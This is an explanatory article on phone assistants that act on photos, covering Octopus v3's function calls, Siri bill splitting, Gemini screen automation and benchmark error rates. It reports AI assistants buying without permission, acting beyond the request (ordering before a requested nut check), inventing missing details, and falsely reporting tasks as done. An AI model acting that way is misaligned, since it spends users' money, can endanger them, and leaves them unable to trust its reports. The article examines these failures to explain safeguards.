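# Phone assistants that buy, email and send messages from a photo: errors, attacks and safeguards

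## How does a photo become an order, an email or a message?

Some phone assistants accept a photo and a short request, then carry out the request in an app or an online service. For example, a user photographs a pineapple and says "order two for me", and the assistant orders two pineapples from a grocery service. Assistants can also send an email or a text message in response to such a request. An action that an assistant starts this way is a photo-triggered action.

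When software only describes a photo, a mistake can do fairly little harm, because the user reads the description and can reject it. An assistant that acts on a photo may spend money or send someone a message before the user has seen how it interpreted the photo. Whether it does depends on the software that turns the photo into an action, and on whether any step in that software waits for the user to confirm.

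*Octopus v3* (Chen and Li, 2024) presents an on-device model, meaning one that runs on the phone itself and not on a company's servers. The model has fewer than one billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which makes it small enough to run on a phone or even on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. It dates from April 2024 and is now outdated, but Chen and Li printed the inputs and outputs of all ten functions in their demonstration, so a reader can follow one request most of the way from the camera to the order.

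### From the photo to a command

In the first stage, which involves no AI, an app gets a photo from the camera. According to Google's *Common intents*, a reference page for Android developers, the camera may return a shrunken copy of the photo as well as saving the full-size file. If the app passes on the shrunken copy, the model doesn't receive much of the photo's detail.

Next, the software resizes the photo to suit the image encoder, a neural network that converts a picture into lists of numbers. Encoders commonly cut the picture into small square patches. In Google's open Gemma 4 models, a patch measures 16 by 16 pixels and is described by 768 numbers, because each of its 256 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder then condenses the patches into a limited number of tokens, the units that a language model processes. In text, a token is a word or part of one. The encoder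 in Octopus v3 builds on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to match pictures with their captions. That training gives a photo of a pineapple and the word "pineapple" similar numerical forms, which allows a model that otherwise handles words to use the photo.

How much detail the model keeps from a photo depends on the number of tokens used to represent it. Google's *Vision understanding* lists five settings for Gemma 4, from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image. At the lowest setting, a whole photo takes up about as many tokens as a few sentences of text. The model should still recognize a pineapple at that setting, but it probably can't read the small print on a medicine box. A developer who wants a faster assistant has a reason to choose a low setting.

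The language model receives the image tokens and the user's words as one sequence, and its output is a tool call: structured text that names a function to run and supplies the values for it. Each value is an argument. For the pineapple, Octopus v3 produced this:

`instacart_shopping('pineapple', 2)`

The first argument, "pineapple", comes from the photo, since the user never said the word. The second comes from the request. Neither the photo nor the request specified a shop, so the model selected Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, from the functions it had. The line therefore contains three decisions, any one of which can be wrong while the others are right.

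Chen and Li handled the choice of function with a device from their previous model, which they described in *Octopus v2* (2024). Developers usually describe the available functions to the model in text along with every request, at a cost of about 1,000 tokens per call by Chen and Li's estimate, and the model then spells out the name of one function piece by piece. Each piece is a chance to go wrong. Octopus v2 instead has one special token, a "functional token", for each function. Training teaches the model what each of these tokens stands for, so the descriptions can stay out of the prompt, and picking a function becomes a choice of one token. A further special token marks the end of the call. (In the examples for Octopus v3, Chen and Li print the function's name where the model emits its token, which makes them readable.)

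With *x* for the photo, *q* for the request, *f* for the function and *a* for the arguments, the model's task splits in two:

P(*f*, *a* | *x*, *q*) = P(*f* | *x*, *q*) × P(*a* | *f*, *x*, *q*)

The first factor is the probability of choosing a given function. Whatever the photo contains, Octopus v3 can choose only from the ten phone functions and an eleventh option, which its training examples use for requests that fit none of the ten. The second factor is the probability of writing particular arguments once the model has chosen a function. The arguments are a much larger source of trouble because they are mostly free text, where the model can write nearly anything. Chen and Li trained Octopus v3 in stages, ending with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and favours those that score well.

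### From the command to the order

A tool call is only text, and the model cannot run it. In Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the model returns the function's name, its arguments and an identifier. The developer's application extracts these, runs the matching function and sends the result back to the model, which writes a reply for the user. The executor is the ordinary software that carries out the tool call. In the pineapple example, it would have to use somebody's Instacart account, find a pineapple on sale and order two.

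Nothing changes outside the conversation until the executor runs the tool call. A change that the call makes there, such as spending money or delivering a message, is a side effect. A mistake does no harm before the call runs, so the natural place for a safeguard is between the model's output and the executor's action.

The simplest safeguard is a confirmation step, in which the user must approve a specific action before it runs. In its guide for developers, Google advises adding one when a tool call has significant consequences, such as placing an order. Nothing in the system enforces this advice. The same guide describes a development kit that can run certain tools automatically as soon as the model calls them, and in the guide's Python example the developer has to switch that behaviour off.

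A permission lets an assistant use an app, a function or data without asking each time. Permission to place grocery orders does not prevent the assistant from ordering the wrong items.

The executor can also stage an action, which means preparing it, for example by filling a cart or writing a draft, and leaving the last step to the user. Android has long supported this for email. Google's *Send data to other apps* explains that one app can pass content to another with the recipients and subject already filled in. The user then sees a finished draft in a familiar email app and chooses whether to send it.

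### What the functions take and what they leave out

Chen and Li define ten functions for Octopus v3. The five with the most at stake spend money or deliver a message. A sixth reports a lost item, and the other four return information: web search results, recycling instructions, interior design suggestions and advice on animal care.

| Function | Arguments | What comes back afterwards |
|---|---|---|
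| `amazon_purchase` | product description, product category | success status, order ID and total price, or an error message |
| `instacart_shopping` | product name, number to order | order status, total cost and expected delivery time, or an error message |
| `doordash_order` | food description, delivery address | true or false |
| `send_email` | one recipient address, subject, message body | true or false |
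| `send_text_message` | message content, phone number | true or false |

The Amazon function is the most basic. It has no argument for a price limit, a quantity or a seller, and no field to record the user's approval. If a user says "buy this, but only if it's under twenty dollars", the model could put the limit in the product description, but it might have no effect there. The model turns the photo into a sentence instead of sending it to the shop, and later software has to match that sentence to one listing.

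The Instacart function takes a quantity but no price limit, shop or size. The DoorDash function, for restaurant deliveries, takes a description of the food and an address, but no restaurant, number of portions or price. It returns only true or false, so the user wouldn't learn from it what the meal cost.

The email and text-message functions both send what Chen and Li call "the information of the photo", meaning words about it, and neither has an argument for the photo itself. In their text-message example, the user supplies only a phone number, and the model writes the whole message from the picture. The recipient doesn't get the picture, so they can't check the message against it.

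The Instacart function returns what Chen and Li call "confirmation details", including the total cost. The phrase can mislead, because these details are a receipt that arrives once the order exists. A careful shopper would want to see the total cost in a confirmation step before the order is placed, while they can still stop it.

Chen and Li restricted some arguments to short lists of allowed values. The recycling function accepts only electronics, plastic or paper as a category, and the animal-care function accepts only feeding, grooming or exercise. Both functions return advice. In the five functions that spend money or send messages, every argument is free text except the Instacart quantity, which can be any whole number.

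Chen and Li chose these functions for a demonstration and introduce them as "10 interesting functions", so it would be unfair to read them as plans for a finished product. An executor behind `amazon_purchase` could look up the listing, show the user the price and wait for confirmation, but the paper doesn't describe such a check or where the payment details come from. The definitions show only that nothing in the tool call itself would stop a mistaken order, so the protection would have to come from the executor.

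Some executor checks are easy to write but catch only malformed calls. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, which introduces an Android system for offering an app's functions to assistants, includes sample code that refuses to create a task with neither a title nor any content. A check like that would pass a mistaken order for 22 pineapples, because 22 is a valid whole number. To catch the mistake, the executor needs a limit set in advance or has to ask the user.

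### Ten examples and no error rate

Chen and Li's evaluation of Octopus v3 consists of ten worked examples, one for each function. Each example has a photo and a request in both English and Chinese. It shows the model's tool calls next to the output of two much larger OpenAI models working together, GPT-4V (which accepts images) and GPT-4.

For the pineapple, Octopus v3 wrote the same call in both languages, and it matched the OpenAI pair's. The outputs also match for a photo of a dog with the request "help me take care of him", where every call is for grooming advice. For other photos the outputs differ, sometimes only by a word. Octopus v3 described one kitchen appliance as a "wall-mounted kitchen appliance for drying dishes", while the OpenAI pair wrote "compact countertop dishwasher". A shop's search engine would very likely return different goods for those two phrases. From one plate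 of Mexican food, Octopus v3 listed chorizo and the OpenAI pair listed refried beans. For the text-message photo, the OpenAI pair identified the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, while Octopus v3 wrote only "golden bridge", which would do little to tell a friend where the sender is.

Nexa AI's product page for its model, *Octopus v3*, promises "highly accurate" function calls and performance on a par with GPT-4V and GPT-4 combined. Ten examples can't support that. They show that a very small model could produce sensible calls from photos, which was a real achievement in early 2024, but they don't show how often it failed. Nothing suggests that the ten cases were a random sample. Even if they had been, and every call had been right, a true error rate as high as 26% would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level.

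Chen and Li gave neither an accuracy figure nor a time for photos, and said only that image input may add "considerable latency", or delay. They had measured both for the text-only predecessor. *Octopus v2* reports 99.524% accuracy on typed requests for 20 Android functions, against 98.571% for GPT-4, with a typical call taking 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on a standard Android phone. All the percentages in that comparison fit a test set of 210 requests. If the test set was that size, Octopus v2 made one mistake and GPT-4 made three.

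Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* presents a later model, less than a third of Octopus v3's maximum size, that turns written requests into phone functions such as sending an email. VentureBeat reported that extra training for the task raised its accuracy on Google's own test from 58% to 85%. That still leaves about one wrong call in seven, even though none of the requests included a picture. Chen and Li used a different test, so the lower score doesn't show that FunctionGemma is the worse model, but it does suggest that 99.5% on 20 well-rehearsed functions is a poor guide to how a small model will perform elsewhere.

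Google now plans to include both parts of the Octopus v3 design, image input and function calls on the phone itself, in its built-in model, Gemini Nano 4. To help developers prepare, it offers the model's predecessor, Gemma 4, which can run on Android phones and make tool calls. 9to5Google (2026) reported in April that Gemini Nano 4 would arrive on flagship phones later that year and extract text and data from images more accurately, and that tool calling would be added during the preview period.

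### Function calls and screen agents

The kind of assistant described so far can perform a task in an app only if someone has written a function for that task. On Android, Google wants app developers to provide these functions through AppFunctions. An app declares what it can do ("create note", "send message"), the operating system keeps an index, and an assistant with the right permission finds the function and runs it. As of May 2026, the connection to Google's Gemini assistant was still in private preview.

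A screen agent instead operates apps as a person would, by reading the screen and tapping. Given the pineapple photo, it would open the Instacart app, read the screen, tap the search box, type "pineapple", read the results, pick one, raise the quantity to two, go to the checkout and tap the button that places the order. The model runs again for each new screen. This takes perhaps a dozen small steps instead of one tool call, and most of them are harmless, but the last one makes the purchase.

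In a direct function call, the camera photo may be the only image the model processes, while a screen agent processes a new screenshot at every step. Those screenshots contain whatever the app displays, including product names and advertisements that strangers wrote. Most research on attacks against phone assistants tests screen agents, so its results don't necessarily apply to an assistant that receives one photo from the user's own camera.

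A confirmation step is easy to add to the function-call design. The executor receives a named function with labelled values, so a developer can write a rule that `amazon_purchase` always waits for approval, and the rule applies even if the model misreads the photo. The executor can also show the user the exact values it is about to use. But a direct call may skip the app's own screens, which show shoppers the price, the seller and a picture of the product. Unless the executor fetches those details, the user sees only "pineapple, 2" when asked to approve the purchase.

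The receiving app can also ask the user to confirm, if the calling app allows it. For alarms and timers, Google provides a setting that lets the calling app require the clock app to skip any confirmation screen. That is a sensible convenience for an alarm, but a shopping function with the same setting would let the calling app skip a check meant to catch its own mistakes.

A screen agent, by contrast, goes through the app's checkout page, which shows the price and delivery address, but the agent presses the final button itself. The page protects human shoppers by making them look at these details, so it gives no protection if the agent taps straight through. The pause has to come from the software that supervises the agent's taps. That software has a harder task than an executor, because a tap is just a position on the screen, with no label to distinguish "place order" from "next photo".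 It has to work out from the screen which tap commits the user, or rely on the model to identify that tap and stop.

Staging avoids some of this difficulty. A screen agent can fill the cart, open the checkout page and return control to the user, who sees the real price and product on the shop's own page before placing the order. The agent still has to identify where to stop, and in an app that sells with a single tap, that point may come earlier than it predicts.

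## Which phones act on photos today, and where do they stop to ask?

Outside China, nearly every phone runs either Apple's or Google's software, and by the end of 2026 both companies had released assistants that can act on images. On an iPhone, the assistant can turn a photo of a restaurant receipt into a request for money from friends. On some Android phones, Google's Gemini assistant can fill a shopping cart, and Google has advertised starting such a task from a photo. Both companies leave the last step before a payment to the user, although Google promises this more firmly in its online shop than in its help pages.

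### Splitting a bill on an iPhone

Apple (2026) announced the iPhone feature on June 8 as part of Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant. MacRumors' *Here's What's New With Visual Intelligence in iOS 27* reports that the Camera app now has a "Siri mode" beside the Photo and Video modes. The user taps the shutter button, Siri analyses the picture, and the phone offers information or an action. Many of these results are harmless, such as nutritional information about a plate of food. Splitting a bill is riskier because the last step happens in Apple Cash, Apple's service for sending money between people.

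A day later, Apple (2026) explained how the splitting works. The user points the camera at a receipt, or picks an existing photo of one, and the phone identifies the items on it. As the user selects what they ate, the phone adds up their share, including tax and tip, and they pay that amount through Apple Cash. The feature also works in Messages, in Wallet (Apple's app for cards and passes), and on a receipt already on the screen. Google Lens, Google's image-recognition tool, could already split receipts in 2019, as Horne pointed out in *Apple's new Siri camera trick is giving strong Google Lens vibes* (2026).

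Apple released Siri AI on September 14 along with its new software, including iOS 27 for iPhones. Four days later, *iOS 27's Wallet app adds feature* (Christoffel, 2026) described bill splitting as part of iOS 27. PhoneArena reported that Siri AI launched as a beta in English, with five more languages due in October. Bill splitting works only in the US, and on iPhones it needs a 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max or a later model. Apple left Siri AI out of the iPhone and iPad release in the European Union, blaming the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms (Apple, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, 2026). Apple also held Siri AI back in China, where it still had regulatory requirements to meet.

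Engadget's *How to split bills and customize passes in Apple Wallet*, written while iOS 27 was still in testing, gives the most detailed account of how to split a bill from a photo. The user opens Visual Intelligence, Apple's set of image-recognition features, points the camera at an itemized receipt and taps a yellow button labelled "Split Bill with Apple Cash". They then choose which contacts to include and review the items and amounts before sending the payment requests.

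This gives the photo less influence than it had in Octopus v3, where the model chose the function itself. The iPhone only suggests a function, and nothing happens unless the user taps the button. The recipients come from the user's contacts, not the photo. A misread receipt could still produce wrong items or prices, but the user reviews these before sending.

Engadget advises checking taxes, tips, discounts and shared appetizers. A receipt lists a plate of nachos but not who shared it, so the split can be unfair even if the assistant reads the receipt perfectly.

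The cost of a mistake depends on whether the user requests money or sends it. In Engadget's steps, one person asks the others for their shares. No money moves until a friend pays, and the friend knows roughly what they ordered, so they could spot a wrong amount. In Apple's announcement, a diner pays back what they owe, so an inflated amount would come straight out of their balance.

Before an ordinary Apple Cash payment goes out, the sender reviews it and then authenticates with Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode, according to an older edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Requesting money involves less checking. In iPhone Life's *How to Send & Request Money Using Apple Pay*, the user taps "Request" and then sends the request as a message. Bill splitting probably ends on the same screens, but Apple didn't mention authentication when it announced the feature, and Engadget's steps end with the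 review.

Siri mode can also turn a physical card with a barcode, such as a gym membership, into a digital pass. The phone prompts the user to save it to Wallet. A badly copied pass might embarrass the user at the gym but would do little other harm.

Apple was less clear about what Siri AI does in other apps. One of its examples is "drafting an email from scratch", which is staging. Another is editing and sharing a set of photos, which delivers something to another person. Apple didn't say in the announcement whether Siri waits for approval before sharing.

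### From a brochure to a tour search

Google announced Gemini Intelligence, a set of AI features built into Android, on May 12, 2026, according to *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026). Two of the examples in Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* start from a photo or the phone's screen. In one, a traveller photographs a brochure in a hotel lobby and says, "Find a tour like this on Expedia for a group of six." In the other, the user has a grocery list open in a notes app, holds down the power button and asks Gemini to build a delivery cart from it. Only the first example uses the camera, and the user probably wrote the grocery list in the second.

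From there, Gemini carries out both tasks as a screen agent. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, Android runs the target app on a virtual device, where the assistant captures what the app displays and simulates taps, swipes and typing. The brochure task therefore combines the risk of misreading the photo with the risk of then processing pages of text that tour operators wrote.

Gemini uses a direct connection to an app instead of the app's screen if one exists, according to Google's help page for screen automation, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. Apps with these connections, called "Connected Apps", have their own settings, so a user who turns screen automation off can still use them. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) lists Spotify, Canva and Google's own office apps among them. Singh also uses Gemini for everyday Gmail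 replies and drafts. An email that started from a photo would therefore probably go through the connection to Gmail, and the stopping rules on Google's help page apply only to screen automation.

### Which Android phones have it

Screen automation is older than the Gemini Intelligence name. It began in March 2026 with six food and ride apps on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and later reached Google's Pixel 10, as Siddiqui reported in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (2026). In July Google announced an expansion to more than 40 apps. By November 12, Siddiqui had found 114 apps on a list that Google sends to phones, up from 106 two days earlier, and another 20 on a test version of Android.

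Google's list restricts which apps Gemini can use when it acts on a photo. Each entry pairs an app with its developer's signing certificate, so a counterfeit copy doesn't qualify. In India, Gemini can order through Zomato and Blinkit but not through their rivals Swiggy and Zepto, which Google hasn't listed. A strange request or a misleading picture shouldn't change that, because the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Some listed apps may not work yet, and Gemini can't operate Microsoft's email app Outlook even though it is on the list.

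In June, Google's help page limited the feature to adults in the US and South Korea. On November 10, Google extended it to the UK, India and Japan. By then, Rijo reports, Gemini Intelligence had reached the Pixel 11 and Samsung's newest folding phones, and Google was adding the Pixel 10 line and Motorola's signature 27. The Motorola phone went on pre-order in the US on November 19. *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop* (Keverenge, 2026) lists groceries, rides and restaurant reservations among the tasks the Pixel 10 update covers. Google calls the feature a beta and releases it gradually, so two people with the same phone may not both have it.

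### Permission to begin

Before Gemini can operate any app, the user must grant a permission that lets it read and interact with what other apps display. The help page lists the settings as "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow".

With "Ask every time", Gemini asks for permission before it opens the shop, so the user approves the attempt without knowing what will end up in the cart. Choosing "Always allow" removes that question, but according to the help page, Gemini should still stop before a payment.

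Singh couldn't find this setting on a Pixel 10 in November. Instead, a small pop-up appeared after the first command, and Singh had to give permission separately for each app. In its security post *Android's Agentic Future*, Google had promised controls for individual apps later in the year, and the pop-ups may be part of that change. They improve on a single switch because a user can allow Gemini to use a taxi app but not a shopping app.

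Gemini may also show a plan and ask the user to confirm or correct it before work begins. If Gemini mistook a photographed kayaking brochure for a sailing one, the plan might reveal the error before Gemini searched through a dozen screens. But Google says the user reviews the plan only "if needed" and doesn't explain when that is.

### Permission to finish

Gemini can involve the user in a running task in two ways. One is "take control", in which Gemini pauses and the user performs the step by hand. Google lists this for entering information such as passwords or payment details, finalizing a transaction, signing in to an app, and creating an account. The other is a confirmation request, in which Gemini asks the user to confirm a step and then performs it itself. Google's examples are sending a message to a driver and changing a delivery address.

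Taking control protects the user more than a confirmation request does, because the user places the order from the shop's own checkout page. Confirming takes only a quick tap, and then Gemini continues.

Google hedges on whether Gemini will stop. It says Gemini "may pause" for the user to take control and "aims to ask" before it sends messages or changes details. Google's security post describes Gemini as "designed to require user confirmation before making purchases". These phrases describe what Google is trying to build, and software designed to stop can still fail to do so.

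Google's help page lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among Gemini's possible errors. Gemini might also tap the wrong button, add the wrong quantity, forget an item or report a task as done when it isn't. It might ask the user to take over a step that it can normally do, which is annoying but safe. Google also says that its safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks and that the user is responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

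Google makes a firmer promise to customers in its online shop, where *Task Assistance with Gemini* states that the assistant "never spends your money or finalizes a booking" until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. This contradicts the list of errors on Google's help page. The help page is the better guide, since Google wrote it for people who already use the feature and need to know how it can fail.

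The pause before an order is placed probably depends at least partly on Gemini recognizing when to stop. Google doesn't explain whether Android itself blocks the tap that places the order or whether Gemini has to recognize that tap and stop. But the developer documentation says the assistant "can hand over control" for purposes such as confirming a transaction, which reads like an option rather than a block enforced by the system.

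### What happened in November's trials

Gemini stopped before payment when Siddiqui, who writes for Android Authority, used a Galaxy S26 Ultra to order food through Zomato. It got out of a dark mode settings screen, searched for the restaurant, found the dish, picked the right portion size and put it in the cart, then left the payment to Siddiqui. A free dessert also ended up in the cart. If a paid extra were added the same way, the user could catch it on the checkout page.

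Singh, at the same site, had Gemini compare Uber prices for a trip to the airport, add groceries on Blinkit and repeat an old coffee order on Zomato. The grocery and coffee orders took some back-and-forth. Singh found that Gemini leaves the final payment to the user, who reviews the checkout page first.

In these trials, on a Samsung phone and a Pixel, Gemini stopped at checkout where Google says it does. A few orders can't show how often it fails to stop, and the reviewers made each request in words, not with a photo. Google has only announced the brochure example. The automation it relies on has shipped, but the trials don't show how well Gemini would turn a photographed brochure into the right search.

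Stopping before payment doesn't undo earlier steps. Google notes that items may stay in the cart if the user abandons an order, so they could be bought by accident with the next one. The assistant may also send a message or enter a new delivery address well before checkout, and Google says only that it "aims to ask" at those points.

Google relies on users to watch Gemini as it works, and its help page calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk". Android provides a live view of the task, a button to stop it and a notification that the user can't dismiss while Gemini is working. But Google also advertises that Gemini works in the background, and an assistant that needs constant watching saves its owner little effort. Singh watched out of fascination and compared it to seeing an infant's first steps, but people are unlikely to keep watching that closely once ordering groceries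 this way becomes routine.

| Product | Trigger | What the assistant does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, bill splitting (US only) | Photo or scan of a receipt | Identifies the items and works out each share | User chooses contacts, reviews the amounts and sends the requests |
| Siri, Wallet passes | Camera pointed at a card with a barcode | Prepares a digital pass | User accepts a prompt to save it |
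| Gemini, brochure (Google's example) | Camera photo and a short request | Searches for a similar tour on Expedia | "Final confirmation" is left to the user |
| Gemini, grocery list (Google's example) | List on the screen and a short request | Fills a delivery cart | "Final confirmation" is left to the user |
| Gemini, food and groceries (tested in November) | Request in words | Finds the items and fills the cart | User reviews the checkout page and pays |
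| Gemini, messages and address changes inside apps | A step within a larger task | Sends the message or changes the address | Gemini "aims to ask" first |

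## How do assistants misread photos, and what does a misreading cost?

An assistant can misread an ordinary photo even when no one is trying to trick it. It may name the wrong product, miscount, misread a digit or fill in a detail that the photo doesn't contain. It may also recognize everything in the photo and still choose the wrong function, or act when the user only wanted information.

Researchers use a similar list for models that only answer questions about images. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which describes a contest in spotting false statements about images, sorts these statements into invented content, wrong descriptions, misread text, miscounts and other errors. An assistant that acts can also describe an image correctly and then take the wrong action.

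The harm from a misreading depends on which part of the tool call is wrong. Buying the wrong brand of rice wastes a few dollars, but getting one digit of a phone number wrong can send a private message to a stranger. Most published tests measure a single step, such as counting or reading a label, and many use models too large to run on a phone.

### The wrong product

Blind and low-vision people already use AI to identify products from photos, and their photos are a demanding test. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models captioned 1,859 of them. Four researchers checked the captions by hand, and a caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right.

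On the 729 clear photos, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified 98.5% of the products. The other 1,130 photos had flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation, and although most human viewers could still describe them, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 74.9%. Accuracy fell further for two open models, from 86.1% to 44.1% for Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and from 86.8% to 36.1% for Molmo 72B. Both are far too big for a phone, and Garg and colleagues found that the smaller versions did even worse.

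For sighted users, the figure is probably between 75% and 98.5%. They can check the framing before they take a picture, but they sometimes take it in a dim kitchen while holding a child.

Some of the mistakes would matter if the assistant were placing an order. Molmo labelled a carton of O Organics almond milk as "Horizon Organic" after reading the word "organics". Horizon is best known for cow's milk, so a shopper with a milk allergy could receive something they can't drink.

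An assistant can describe a product correctly and still choose the wrong listing. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that match a photo to a product catalogue, including CLIP-type models, which Octopus v3's image encoder builds on. The right product was among the top five matches 94.5% of the time, but accuracy dropped by 17.5% when only the first match counted. An assistant that bought the first match would therefore get the wrong item more than one time in five, whereas a list of five candidates would usually let the user see the right one.

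### The wrong number

In the pineapple example, the user said "two", so the model didn't have to count. It does have to count when the quantity comes from the picture, as in "order a chair cushion for each of these chairs".

*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on 180 photos with two to ten objects each. The version with 8 billion parameters counted the objects exactly in 66% of the photos, and the 32-billion version in 69%. Across all these photos, their answers were off by about half an object on average, so a wrong answer typically missed by one or two. In photos with 8 to 80 objects, the 8-billion version was exactly right 11% of the time and the 32-billion version 25%.

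Prompting the models to list the objects first raised the larger version's score on the easier photos to 82% but lowered the smaller version's to 58%. A prompt that helps a large model on a server may therefore not help a smaller one on a phone.

*CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes poor counting to training, because encoders such as CLIP learn almost nothing about number from the captions they are trained on. Groups of different objects are even harder to count, according to *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), which is a problem for anyone who wants to restock a fridge from a photo of its shelves.

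Misread digits are harder to notice than miscounts, because the user can't check them at a glance. *Intention-Aware Semantic Agent Communications for AI Glasses* (2026) gives an example from smart glasses. To save bandwidth, one version of the system extracted the text from a photo of an Indonesian receipt and sent only that text to the model. The photo had a low resolution, and the extraction misread 36,000 as 38,000, which the model then reported as the subtotal. When the model received the image itself, it answered correctly.

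The rest of that receipt could have exposed the mistake. It listed 14,000 in change, and the garbled cash line looks like 50,000, which leaves 36,000 for the purchase. A phone number can't be checked this way, and if the model misreads one digit, it may well produce somebody else's number. A misread house number can also be a real address, so the groceries could go to a neighbour.

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 18 models on degraded images of text and found that the most accurate models on clean images weren't necessarily the most robust. Performance fell much more on charts and tables than on ordinary documents. This is a concern for anyone who photographs price lists, which are tables.

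A model specialized for reading text can fail badly on blurred images that barely affect a small general model. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested several models on the script used for Hindi. On clean images, they all scored within a few points of one another. Under blur, the character error rate of DeepSeek-OCR, a specialized model, rose from 3.6% to 112%. (A rate above 100% means there were more errors than characters in the original, which can happen when a model keeps generating text.) The error rate of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a general model small enough for a phone, barely changed.

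The ordinary software around a model can affect accuracy as much as the model itself. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a phone app whose developers switched to a vision model with two billion parameters in November 2026 and also fixed how the app cropped rotated text. On handwritten prescriptions, the cropping fix accounted for most of the improvement. It cut the character error rate on the important lines by about 37 percentage points, though this estimate is rough, with an interval from 16 to 54 points.

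The same app checks the numbers in the model's output for each drug against the line of text for that drug. This should catch a dose that the model invented or copied from the next medicine on the list. It can't catch a digit that the app misread, because the line contains the same wrong digit.

### Details that the photo doesn't contain

A function needs a value for each required argument, even if neither the photo nor the request supplies one. The model should ask the user for a missing value, but it may make one up.

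The published training examples for Octopus v3 show how a model can learn this habit. In one, the user asks the assistant to identify the fruit in a kitchen scene and order some for a party. The sample answer is an Instacart order for 20 bananas, though neither the request nor the description of the photo gives a number. A model trained on this example practices picking a quantity when it should ask.

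In other examples, the messages contain gaps or false statements. One email refers to "the attached image", although the email function can't attach anything. Another, addressed to a potential retailer, ends with the placeholders "[Your Name]" and "[Your Company]". In a third, the user wants the assistant to read the brand on a hat's label and text it to someone. The message offers "brand details" of a black, wide-brimmed hat but never names the brand.

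These examples were chosen because they go wrong, and many others in the set look sensible. They don't give an error rate for the training data, let alone for the finished model. One of them still handles missing information well. The user asks for a report about a mug lost under a desk, and the report includes the caveat that the photo shows no clear view of a mug.

The finished model's output also included invented details. In Chen and Li's kitchen appliance example, the description for Amazon ended with "including white rice and black edges". A search engine that matched the word "rice" might return a rice cooker.

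*Mirage Probes* (2026) recounts earlier work in which models confidently, and often correctly, answered questions about images that the researchers had left out. A plausible product name is therefore weak evidence that the model used the photo, since it might have guessed the name from the wording of the request.

A test of whether models invent details has to include questions whose correct answer is "I can't tell". *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests nine open models, including a phone-sized Gemma 4, by asking about illegible text or absent objects. It grades the answers on a five-level scale, from admitting that the target is missing to describing it in invented detail. *JaWildText* (2026) similarly uses 1,151 photographed Japanese receipts, with an answer key that marks each missing field as empty. A model can then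 earn credit for leaving a field blank, as a careful assistant should before asking the user.

### The wrong function

In another Octopus v3 training example, the user asks for a feeding schedule for an elderly bulldog to be sent to the vet's phone number. The target answer looks up feeding advice for a bulldog but omits the dog's age and the vet's number. The request needs both a lookup and a message, but the example allows only one tool call. The user may wrongly assume that the vet has the schedule.

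In a second example, the user asks the assistant to send a supplier a request for a replacement water filter. The request is labeled as a lost-item report, though nobody has lost a filter. The user hadn't given the supplier's email address or phone number, so the assistant couldn't have used either message function without inventing one. The right response was to ask the user for one of these.

The example puts a crushed soda can in the recycling category "plastic", but the function's list of categories has no entry for metal. Short lists of allowed values keep nonsense out of a tool call, but they also force a wrong answer when the right one isn't listed. An "other" category would have fixed this.

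These three errors do little harm, because in each case the assistant gives advice or a report instead of taking the intended action. The same kind of error would do more harm if the assistant confused two shopping functions, or confused drafting an email with sending it.

### Acting when the user asked for a look

In the most worrying training example, a user ordering for a nut-free household asks the assistant to "Scan and identify any nuts in this dish before ordering". The target answer is a DoorDash order for a curry with "potential chicken or paneer", which "needs to be nut-free". The user wanted the dish checked first and ordered only if it had no nuts. The order is placed without that check, so avoiding nuts depends on someone at the restaurant reading the description.

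The training examples for Octopus v3's eleventh option, "none of these functions", mostly pair a picture with an unrelated request about the phone, such as turning on dark mode. They do little to teach a model that a user who asks "Is this any good?" about a blender wants an opinion and isn't asking it to buy the blender.

The nearest measurement is Apple's *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 258 tasks in a simulated set of apps with 511 tools. Each task involves three to six images and a conversation of two to five rounds. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, completed 48.8% of the tasks and failed the other 132. In 12 of these failures, about 5% of all tasks, its only fault was doing something outside the task, such as creating an extra entry. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, such failures made up about 8% of all tasks.

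These figures could overstate or understate how often models place unwanted orders. They include harmless leftovers from earlier attempts, but exclude tasks where the model took an unwanted action and also made another mistake. Every task called for some action, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would act when the user only asks a question.

Misread images were a much bigger problem. In 70 of Opus's 132 failures, the model followed the right steps but took wrong information from an image. It misidentified an object in 29 of those cases and misread fine text in 16. *M^3-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested models with 232 tools, also found that they were particularly weak at giving tools the right arguments.

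Ma and colleagues graded the results with another AI model, which passed 34% of a sample in which human reviewers passed 44%, so the true success rates are probably somewhat higher. The tasks are also much longer than "order two for me", and stronger models have come out since, so a 49% success rate here doesn't mean that half of all photo orders would fail.

### Phone-sized models and server models

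Small models fail for different reasons. The four-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 completed 11.6% of the tasks in Apple's simulation. In about half of its failures, it didn't carry out the main steps at all, so it often didn't get far enough for a misread label to matter.

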